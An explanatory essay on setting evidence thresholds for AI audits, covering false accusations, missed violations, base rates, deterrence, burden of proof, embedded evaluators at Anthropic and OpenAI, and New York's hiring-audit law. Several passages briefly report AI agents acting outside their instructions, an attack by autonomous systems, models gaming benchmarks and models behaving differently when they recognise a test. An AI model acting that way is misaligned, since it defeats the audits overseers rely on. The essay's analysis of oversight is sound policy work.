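# Setting Decision Thresholds for AI Audits: False Accusations, Missed Violations and Sanctions

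## What an AI audit decides and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI audit is an outside examination of whether a developer, or a model it has built, meets a stated requirement. The requirement may come from a law, a contract or the developer's own published safety policy. The auditor collects evidence and finds that the developer either met the requirement or did not. The audit can be wrong in two ways. A false accusation is a finding of violation against a developer that complied. A missed violation is a finding of compliance, or no finding at all, for a developer that did not comply. Both mistakes matter more when a finding can lead to a fine or a ban on release. Someone then has to decide how strong the evidence must be, which depends on how often each mistake happens and how much damage it does.

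### Auditors and their access

AI auditing is young, and much of its vocabulary still comes from proposals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term for third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The proposed auditors would have access to non-public information: model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company as well as the product on sale, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. For example, the safety organisation Apollo Research reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers often received only the finished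 model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems that arose much earlier in development.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI generally. Towards the lower end of the scale, auditors rely on information the company supplies and can mainly assess the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible in January 2026, and an auditor could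 rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. A clean finding at the levels now within reach therefore rests on the unstated assumption that the developer did not hide anything important.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Under the pledge, quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), their role would include verifying adherence to safety commitments and reporting incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).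 Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls within them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian-language article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

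Those categories can cover a lot of material. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers. Outsiders could read the conclusions but could not retrace how METR reached them. These terms were still better than those of an earlier contract, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That contract gave Anthropic the right to stop publication altogether, though it made no redactions.

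OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internal workings, helps to monitor training. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception.

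Limits on publication differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information and that Transluce cannot publish anything about models used only internally. The full text goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), forbid redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They also bar Apollo from publishing what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps gossip from being published as an accusation, but it will also keep some true tips from being published. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

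In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that this fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

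Auditors may also lack independence because of who chooses and pays them. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that experts doubt reviewers' independence while the two companies choose their own. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic, but Gyges objects that METR's staff have close social ties to the labs and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. An auditor in that position has more reason to overlook a violation than to invent one, so its bias is probably towards missed violations.

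### Four kinds of alleged violation

How often an audit goes wrong depends heavily on what the auditor is trying to establish.

Suppose a rule requires developers to publish a risk report before they release a model. The auditor checks whether the report exists and whether its date is earlier than the release date. A second auditor should get the same answer, and a wrongly accused developer can end the matter by producing the report. The auditor may still have looked in the wrong place, or the two sides may disagree about whether a minor update counts as a new model, but such disputes are usually easy to settle. If the rule requires an *adequate* report, the finding is no longer nearly certain, because the auditor has to judge what is adequate.

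A false public statement is harder to prove, since the auditor must compare it with facts that only the company holds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a borderline case. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." METR read a private version of the document, which gave a central estimate just under two. According to that version, the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a figure above two was plausible. METR derived 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public sentence agreed with the central estimate, so a charge of falsehood would probably fail. A charge that it misled readers about the uncertainty would be stronger. Outsiders could not have argued either point without access to the private text.

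Unreported incidents are easier to prove than to rule out. One authentic log can show that an incident took place, and the auditor then needs to show only that the reporting duty applied and that no report followed. An empty search proves much less, because the record may be in a system the auditor never saw. The missing Slack access and the lists of pre-approved employees therefore matter most here. The concern is practical. Сизов notes that from late August to mid-October 2026, a new case of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two.

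The fourth kind of violation, a model whose measured behaviour exceeds a limit, is a statistical estimate from the start. Suppose a rule lets a model comply with at most 1% of a defined class of harmful requests. The auditor cannot try every possible request, so she draws 1,000 at random and counts 14 harmful answers, a rate of 1.4%. A model whose true rate is exactly 1%, which is within the limit, would produce 14 or more harmful answers in about 13% of such samples by chance. A model with a true rate of 1.4% would produce ten or fewer, and so appear to be within the limit, about 17% of the time.

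The choice of analysis adds uncertainty beyond luck in sampling. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a composite of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. No law caps that rate of growth, but if one capped it at twice the earlier rate, the verdict on Anthropic could depend on which analysis the auditor preferred.

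A dispute of this type already exists over a limit that Anthropic set for itself. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and doubts that the words "verifying" and "auditing" fit the present state of the science. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might undermine human control, and that good benchmark scores may show only that training taught a model to game the benchmark. This objection applies most strongly to audit findings based on measured behaviour, and hardly at all to findings that documents are missing.

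### One hundred audits

In a hypothetical example, an auditor examines 100 developers under the same rule. Of these, 20 broke the rule and 80 complied, though nobody knows this at the time. The auditor scores the evidence on each developer from 0 to 10, where a higher score means stronger evidence of a violation. The regulator acts on any score of 6 or more.

| | Developer broke the rule | Developer complied | Total |
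|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding of violation** | 16 correct findings | 8 false accusations | 24 |
| **No finding of violation** | 4 missed violations | 72 correct clearances | 76 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of audited cases that involve a violation, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the audit flags: 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of compliant cases that the audit wrongly flags: 8 out of 80, or 10%. This rate is calculated from all compliant cases rather than flagged cases, so it differs from the chance that an accusation is mistaken, which also depends on the base rate. The decision threshold is the strength of evidence at which the regulator acts, here a score of 6.

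The regulator is free to move that threshold. Suppose the auditor's scores stay exactly as they were and only the cut-off changes.

| Regulator acts on a score of | False accusations | False-positive rate | Missed violations | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 20 | 25% | 1 | 95% |
| 6 or more | 8 | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| 8 or more | 2 | 2.5% | 10 | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 6 to 8 avoids six false accusations but misses six more violators. Lowering it from 6 to 4 catches three more violators but falsely accuses twelve more developers. This trade-off arises because the two groups' scores overlap, with some compliant developers scoring higher than some violators. When the scores don't overlap, as when the auditor only has to check whether a report exists, almost any threshold works without a trade-off. When they do overlap, only better evidence can reduce both errors together.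 More tests or wider access to records would separate the two groups' scores more clearly.

Thresholds of 6 and 8 both produce twelve wrong findings, so we can't choose between them by counting mistakes. The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and to whom.

### Who pays for each mistake

A false accusation most obviously harms the accused firm. It may pay a fine and legal fees, delay a release, and lose customers who never hear that the finding was wrong. Its users may lose a product they rely on. The public loses whatever good the model would have done, and the regulator's staff spend their time on the wrong company. Honest competitors may gain some business in the short run, but they learn that complying with the rule doesn't protect them, and some will spend money on defensive paperwork instead of safety.

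A missed violation benefits the violator and spreads the loss among other people. Users keep trusting a model that is less safe than they believe. Members of the public who never dealt with the developer can be harmed by a cyberattack or a system that escapes control. Honest competitors, who paid for the tests and safeguards that their rival skipped, must still match its prices and release dates.

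Either error damages the regulator's credibility, but at different times. A falsely accused firm is identifiable, has a legal budget and has every reason to complain immediately. A missed violation usually goes unnoticed until something goes wrong, and then people start to doubt every other clearance the regulator has issued. A regulator that judges its accuracy by the complaints it receives will hear mostly about false accusations and will tend to set its threshold too high.

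## Turning the costs of each error into a threshold

Suppose a regulator reads an audit report and concludes that there is a 70% chance the developer broke the rule. Imposing a sanction would carry a 30% risk of a false accusation, while doing nothing would carry a 70% risk of a missed violation. The better choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Once the regulator has estimated both harms, it can use a simple calculation to find how probable a violation must be to justify a sanction.

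Call the cost of a false accusation C_FP and the cost of a missed violation C_FN. Each is the extra harm compared with deciding that case correctly, so a correct decision costs nothing. Let p be the probability of a violation, given all the evidence. A sanction then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The regulator should impose the sanction when holding back costs more:

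p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed violation, and falls to 10% if the missed violation is nine times as harmful.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Multiplying both by a thousand doesn't change it, so high stakes alone don't justify stricter proof. Courts often assume that they do, but Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that they usually argue from what an innocent defendant stands to lose and leave out what society loses when a guilty one goes free.

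The rule can now break the tie between cut-offs of 6 and 8, which each produced twelve wrong findings in the example of 100 audits. The table gives the total weight of the mistakes, with each mistake of the less serious kind counting as one unit.

| Regulator acts on a score of | Equal costs | False accusation 9 times worse | Missed violation 9 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 21 | 181 | 29 |
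| 6 or more | 12 | 76 | 44 |
| 8 or more | 12 | 28 | 92 |
| Never | 20 | 20 | 180 |

When missed violations are nine times worse than false accusations, the regulator should act on a score of 4. When false accusations are nine times worse, a cut-off of 8 does less harm than one of 6, but never acting does even less. Ten of the twelve developers who scored 8 or more had broken the rule, which is 83%, short of the required 90%. Unless scores of 9 and 10 are much more reliable than 8s, this audit is too weak to support a sanction that is so harmful when wrong. The regulator would need better evidence or a milder penalty.

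### From a probability to the strength of the evidence

An audit usually produces evidence, such as a log entry or a count of failed tests, rather than a probability of violation. To get that probability, the regulator has to combine the evidence with how common violations are. Günther (2026) argues in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* that judges should minimise expected "justice costs". The account covers both the threshold for finding someone guilty and the probability of guilt a judge should start from.

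The arithmetic is easier in odds. A 5% base rate means odds of 1 to 19 that a given developer broke the rule. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a violation than if there was none. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1,000. A hair colour match has a likelihood ratio of 40, and a DNA match has a ratio of 200. Together they raise the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%, which would just miss a 90% threshold.

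Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If two cameras point at the same spot and the first films someone who looks like the defendant, the second probably will too. Two auditors who run the same benchmark with the same automated grader are likewise likely to make the same mistakes, so the regulator shouldn't count their agreement as two separate confirmations.

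In odds, the cost-based rule tells the regulator to act when the odds of violation exceed C_FP/C_FN. The evidence therefore has to satisfy:

likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × odds of compliance

At a 5% base rate, the odds of compliance are 19 to 1. A 90% threshold corresponds to a cost ratio of 9, so the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least 9 × 19 = 171 to meet it. In the example of 100 audits, a score of 6 or more was only eight times as common among violators as among compliant developers, which is a likelihood ratio of 8.

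| Probability threshold | Ratio needed at a 20% base rate | Ratio needed at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 4 | 19 |
| 90% | 36 | 171 |

The 0.44 in the first row is awkward because a ratio below 1 means that the evidence favours the developer. A regulator with these costs would punish a developer whose audit was mildly reassuring, and every developer it hadn't audited. Many philosophers of law deny that a probability, however high, is enough by itself for legal proof. Their objection is persuasive when the sanction is a fine, since it is hard to defend fining a company because a fifth of its competitors cheat. It is less persuasive when the regulator is deciding whether to let a dangerous product onto the market.

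### Standards of proof

The law gives courts a standard of proof, the degree of certainty they need before they may find a violation, so they don't calculate a new threshold for each case. The lowest of the three main standards is the balance of probabilities, which American courts call the preponderance of the evidence. Lawyers usually read it as anything above 50%. "Clear and convincing evidence" has no official number, though Kaplow notes that some people loosely associate it with 75%. "Beyond reasonable doubt" has no official number either. If it means 95%, many prosecutions could meet it, but a requirement of 99.99% would make most convictions impossible. Under the formula, a threshold of 50% implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, 75% that a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, and 95% that it is nineteen times as bad.

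A legislature that wants a particular ratio of errors can't get it just by choosing a probability threshold. It also has to know how accurate its auditors are. The best-known cost ratio in law comes from the jurist William Blackstone, who said it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many readers convert this into a threshold of 10/11, or 91%. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) shows that this threshold won't generally produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, because the outcome also depends on how well juries can tell the guilty from the innocent. In the 100 audits, cut-offs of 6 and 8 are equally good when the two errors have equal costs, but a cut-off of 6 misses one violator for every two false accusations, while a cut-off of 8 misses five for every one.

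The American courts' reason for using a 50% threshold in civil cases doesn't transfer easily to AI audits. In *Grogan v. Garner* (1991), the Supreme Court said that this standard divides the risk of error roughly equally between the parties, and presumed that it applies between private litigants unless "particularly important individual interests or rights are at stake". A regulator and a developer aren't two private litigants, and mistakes in either direction largely affect people outside the case. The two kinds of mistake are unlikely to be equally harmful.

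A finding with several parts can pass a 50% test on each part even when the finding as a whole is probably false. A charge of failing to report an incident, for example, depends on the incident, the duty to report it and the missing report. If each part is 70% probable and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 34%. Lawyers call this the conjunction paradox. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that it disappears if courts treat the standard as a ratio between probabilities instead of an absolute 0.5. The cost-based rule avoids it more simply, because p is the probability of the whole violation. An audit report that gives a separate confidence level for each part will make the case look stronger than it is.

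### The economic objection

The calculation so far treats the developer's conduct as fixed and works out the best response to it. Many economists think this is the wrong way to decide on fines. Most of a fine's value comes from how the prospect of it changes what developers do, since it can't undo a violation that has already happened.

The modern version of this idea comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968). It assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in another way. Society should then choose the levels of enforcement and punishment that minimise its total losses, including the cost of enforcement. Suppose a developer can save $10 million by skipping a required test. If it has a 50% chance of being fined, any fine above $20 million should deter it.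 If the chance is 1%, the fine has to exceed $1 billion. Since inspections cost money and announcing a larger fine costs almost nothing, the cheapest policy appears to be to inspect rarely and punish severely.

Two recent models of auditing show problems with that policy. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) simulates audits of machine unlearning, the removal of someone's data from a trained model at their request. Raising the fine above a certain level added little compliance. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) considers a firm that screens applicants and audits some of them to catch cheats. When the firm doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, it chooses severe penalties and little detection. A planner who counts that harm audits more and penalises less. In this model, once there are enough audits to keep the cheats out, more audits only flag honest applicants, and eventually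 the qualified ones stop applying. A regulator that pays for inspections out of its own budget but doesn't bear the harm of its mistakes has the same incentives as the firm.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, as the economist Ivan Png pointed out in a 1986 paper on judicial error. A developer deciding whether to obey a rule compares the fines it expects if it breaks the rule with the fines it expects if it complies, so the risk of being fined despite complying reduces its incentive to obey.

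Suppose the regulator audits half of all developers and fines each one it finds in violation $40 million. The audit has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. A violator expects to pay 0.5 × 0.8 × $40 million, or $16 million, and a compliant developer expects to pay $2 million. Obeying the rule therefore saves $14 million in expected fines, so a developer that could save $12 million by skipping the test will still run it. If the false-positive rate rises to 30% while sensitivity stays at 80%, the compliant developer expects to pay $6 million. Obeying then saves only $10 million, and the same developer does better by skipping the test.

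The regulator could restore the lost deterrence by raising the fine to $56 million, but an honest developer would then expect to pay $8.4 million and might leave the business. Png proposed subsidising the activity, but it would be hard to persuade voters to subsidise AI companies. Reducing audit errors is a more attractive solution. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, analyse why reducing error is valuable and how it changes the best probability and size of sanctions. In this example, an audit with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would make obedience worth $14 million with a fine of $33 million. The honest developer's expected payment would fall from $2 million to about $0.8 million.

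The cut-offs in the 100 audits rank differently when judged by deterrence. For a given fine and audit rate, deterrence depends on sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. That difference is 70 percentage points at a cut-off of 4, 70 at 6 and 47.5 at 8. Moving from 6 to 8 removes about a third of the deterrence, while moving from 6 to 4 adds none and produces more false accusations. Under the cost-based rule, 4 was the best cut-off when missed violations were nine times worse than false accusations, but 6 is better if the fine is only meant to deter.

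### Lawful activity that developers give up

Png's argument is about a developer choosing between obeying and cheating. But some developers will respond to the risk of false accusations by abandoning a lawful project, which economists call chilling. Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, found that models that include chilling give strikingly different results from models with deterrence alone.

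*Burden of Proof* analyzes what happens when a court slightly lowers the required strength of evidence. The expected penalty rises for people considering a harmful act, and also for people considering a harmless act that looks similar. The benefit is the number of harmful acts deterred, multiplied by the net harm of each, meaning its harm minus the offender's gain. The loss is the number of harmless acts deterred, multiplied by the value of each. The court should keep lowering the threshold until the benefit of a further small reduction equals the loss.

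Suppose, using Kaplow's figures, that a change in the threshold raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained about 105 from the act. If each act does 300 of harm, society is better off by about 195 for each one deterred. The same change raises the expected penalty for a harmless act from 10 to 12, and each harmless act that someone gives up was worth about 11. One deterred violation therefore makes up for about eighteen abandoned lawful projects. If the change would lead people to abandon more than eighteen lawful projects for each violation it deters, the court should leave the threshold alone.

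In AI, the abandoned projects might include a useful model that behaves close to a legal limit. They might also include voluntary safety research, if a developer fears that a regulator will use a worrying published result as evidence against it. Losing that research would be particularly bad for auditing, which relies on developers' own records.

The comparison doesn't include the probability that this particular defendant is guilty, so the best threshold can be far above or far below 50%. It should be high if many lawful acts resemble violations and the violations do little damage. It should be low if few lawful acts resemble violations and the violations are very harmful and easy to deter.

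A stricter standard of proof can increase the number of false accusations even as it lowers their rate. Suppose an audit wrongly flags 10% of 80 lawful releases, which makes 8 mistakes. A stricter standard halves the rate to 5%, and developers respond by going ahead with 100 borderline but lawful releases they would otherwise have dropped. The audit now makes 9 mistakes in 180 cases. This would look like a failure in the regulator's statistics, but it is an improvement because each honest developer is less likely to be wrongly flagged and the public has more useful products.

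The best threshold also depends on how cases arise. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, finds important differences among random audits, monitoring by officials watching for violations, and investigations that begin after someone notices harm. A standard that works for routine audits of every developer may be wrong for an inquiry into a known incident.

### Punishing the past and permitting the future

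The two approaches suit different decisions, so they conflict less than they appear to. A fine responds to something a developer has already done, while a licence determines what it may do next. If a regulator refuses permission to release a model, the refusal directly prevents the harm or loses the benefit, so it matters a great deal whether that particular model is dangerous. Kaplow concludes that in such decisions regulators should weight probabilities by harms and benefits, as doctors do when they choose a treatment, and notes that agencies approving drugs already do roughly this. For licences, the economic analysis therefore leads to a rule close to the cost-based one.

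The answers differ most for past conduct. Suppose a developer probably broke a testing rule for a model that it has since withdrawn. The model can't hurt anyone now, so on a narrow view letting the violation pass does no harm, and the decision rule would never support a fine. The economic approach might still justify a large one, because it would deter other developers. If a developer instead breached a rule through a fault it couldn't practically have foreseen, a fine would deter nobody in that position, but there may be good reason to take the model off the market.

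Some sanctions, such as suspending a developer's permission to release models, both punish past conduct and prevent future harm. For these, Kaplow adds up both kinds of benefit and compares them with both kinds of cost. A regulator can still use the simple formula if it counts deterrence as part of C_FN and chilling as part of C_FP. It then has to estimate how developers will react, which is harder than estimating the damage in a single case.

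### Who should have to prove what

A threshold sets how strong the evidence must be, and the party with the burden of proof loses when there isn't enough. The threshold affects who has that burden, because without further evidence the developer wins only if the base rate of violations is below it. If the base rate is 5% and the threshold is 50%, the developer wins by default and the regulator has to produce evidence. If a missed violation is 99 times as costly as a false accusation, the threshold is 1%. At the same base rate, the developer now loses by default, and to win it has to produce evidence at least five times as probable under compliance as under a violation.

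The strongest argument for putting the burden of proof on the regulator is that governments can abuse their power. A government can choose whom to investigate and concentrate its resources on that target. Kaplow regards this as an important reason for demanding strong proof in criminal cases, and adds that civil cases against companies may be almost as useful to overzealous officials. If the law presumed AI developers to be in violation, a government that disliked a model's answers about the government's conduct could easily punish the company. The developer might also be unable to clear itself, since logs with no trace of an incident don't prove that none occurred. But high thresholds also protect real offenders, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which prosecutions are abusive.

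One argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer has the information. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, observe that when the regulator must prove non-compliance, a developer that keeps its data, training methods and model weights private has considerable room to evade the rules. If missing evidence counts against the developer, the developer has a reason to produce it. The case is stronger for catastrophic harm, because deterrence depends on the offender's ability to pay. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, and may not survive to pay anything. Society already accepts this reasoning for nuclear power plants, whose operators need permission before they start.

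Singh and colleagues also propose a way to shift the burden when the regulator can see only a model's behaviour. The provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence whose value depends on how its model performs in tests. The regulator designs the licences so that a provider with a compliant model expects to profit, while one with a non-compliant model expects to lose money and stays away. They prove that this can work perfectly only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

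Ordinary checklists of requirements often fail that condition. Suppose a model may comply with at most 1% of harmful requests about chemistry and at most 1% of those about hacking. A model that scores 0.1% on chemistry and 1.8% on hacking fails, and so does one with the scores reversed. But a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random scores 0.95% on both tests and passes, without improving either model. If the regulator tightens the rules enough to stop this, it will also reject some compliant providers.

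The threshold may also require more evidence than testing can practically supply. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the cost-based rule to release decisions that rely on red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. The worse an unsafe release would be compared with a delay, the more evidence a clean result must supply, and for rare harms the number of tests needed soon becomes impractical. For a harm that occurs in fewer than about one in 72,000 responses, even 100,000 independent prompts without a failure would shift the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. A law that accepted only such tests as proof of safety would in effect ban safe models as well as unsafe ones.

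Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence for these harms. In an illustrative case, an expert team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, and three independent failures shift them by a factor of more than 700. The regulator would need to know those success rates, which requires testing the team against a model already known to be dangerous. It would also need some assurance that the new model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

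The two arguments are persuasive for different decisions. The danger of abuse is greatest when the government wants to punish, and a fine for past conduct can usually wait until the regulator has proved its case. The catastrophe argument is strongest before the release of a model that could do irreversible harm. Even then, it justifies demanding proof only if it is feasible to gather enough evidence to meet that demand.

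### When nobody knows the costs

Both sides rely on a cost ratio that nobody has measured for AI. Suppose wrongly blocking a model costs society $200 million, and the catastrophe a rule is meant to prevent would cost $1 trillion. The cost of a missed violation then depends on how much the violation raises the chance of catastrophe.

| Added chance of catastrophe | Cost of a missed violation | Threshold for blocking the model |
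|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 2% |

Informed people could defend any of these rows. The first leads to something like the criminal standard of proof, and the last to a presumption that the model is unsafe. The $200 million is no more certain, since it has to include the good that the model would have done. The added risk must also come from the violation itself. For example, filing an adequate report two days late hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe, however dangerous the developer's industry may be.

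Kaplow admits that the quantities in the economic approach are also hard to estimate, such as how many harmful and lawful acts a small change in the threshold would discourage. Defaulting to 50% doesn't avoid the problem, because that choice also implies a claim about costs.

A regulator can still make some decisions without an exact ratio. Rearranging the formula shows that a sanction is justified as long as C_FP/C_FN is below p/(1 − p). If the evidence makes a violation 97% probable, the regulator should act unless a false accusation is more than about 32 times as harmful as a missed violation. At 60%, the limit is only 1.5, so people who disagree slightly about the ratio can reach different decisions. The regulator could publish the range of ratios it considers reasonable before any audit begins, and impose a sanction only when every ratio in that range justifies it.

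## How the rate of noncompliance changes what a finding means

In the example of 100 audits, a cut-off of 6 produced 24 accusations, of which 16 were correct. The positive predictive value, the share of accusations that are correct, was therefore two-thirds. In an industry where fewer developers break the rule, a larger share of the accusations at the same cut-off would be false.

Suppose the base rate is 5% instead of 20%. In 2,000 audits, the auditor examines 100 violators and 1,900 compliant developers. With a sensitivity of 80%, she flags 80 of the violators. With a false-positive rate of 10%, she also flags 190 compliant developers. Only 80 of her 270 accusations are true, or 30%. If she lowers the false-positive rate to 1%, she wrongly flags 19 developers, and 80 of 99 accusations are true, or 81%.

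Write B for the base rate, S for sensitivity and F for the false-positive rate. The general formula, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests, is:

positive predictive value = (S × B) / (S × B + F × (1 − B))

The share of accusations that are correct equals the share of audits that end in a correct accusation divided by the share that end in any accusation, correct or false. When violations are rare, better sensitivity hardly increases the share of accusations that are correct. An auditor who caught all 100 violators but still wrongly flagged 10% of compliant parties would raise that share only from 30% to 34%, because compliant parties outnumber violators nineteen to one.

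A regulator can also start from the share of accusations it wants to be true, V, and work out how often the audit may wrongly flag a compliant developer. Solving the formula for F gives:

highest acceptable F = S × B/(1 − B) × (1 − V)/V

The table assumes a sensitivity of 80% throughout. If 95% of accusations must be true, the last fraction, which is the highest allowed ratio of false to true accusations, is 1/19. At a 5% base rate, B/(1 − B) is also 1/19, so the highest acceptable false-positive rate is 0.8 × 1/19 × 1/19, or about 0.2%. That allows roughly four false accusations in 1,900 audits of compliant developers. At a 30% base rate, the limit is 1.8%.

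| Base rate | Accusations true if F is 10% | Accusations true if F is 1% | Highest F that keeps 95% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 45% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 30% | 81% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 95% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 77% | 97% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 89% | 99% | 4.2% |

Whether 95% is the right target depends on how harmful false accusations and missed violations are. A higher base rate also makes a clearance less reliable, although it makes a finding of violation more reliable. With a 10% false-positive rate and a 5% base rate, about 1% of the developers the auditor clears have broken the rule. If half of all developers have broken it, that share rises to 18%.

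### What is known about compliance

Nobody has measured the rate of noncompliance among frontier developers. The AI rule with the best-documented compliance record is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and applies to employers that use automated tools in hiring and promotion. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for disparities by sex and race. It must also publish a summary and notify candidates. Most of these employers use software that another company built, so their record is only indirect evidence about developers.

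For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They did this in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The students found audit reports from 14 of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, but the other 253 may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said it didn't apply to them. The share of covered employers that failed to publish an audit could be anywhere from zero, if the law covered none of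 the 253, to about 95%, if it covered all of them. The study uses "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the violators.

A longer search had the same problem. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which made it harder to check whether they had complied the year before.

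In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's AI hiring law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of noncompliance, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

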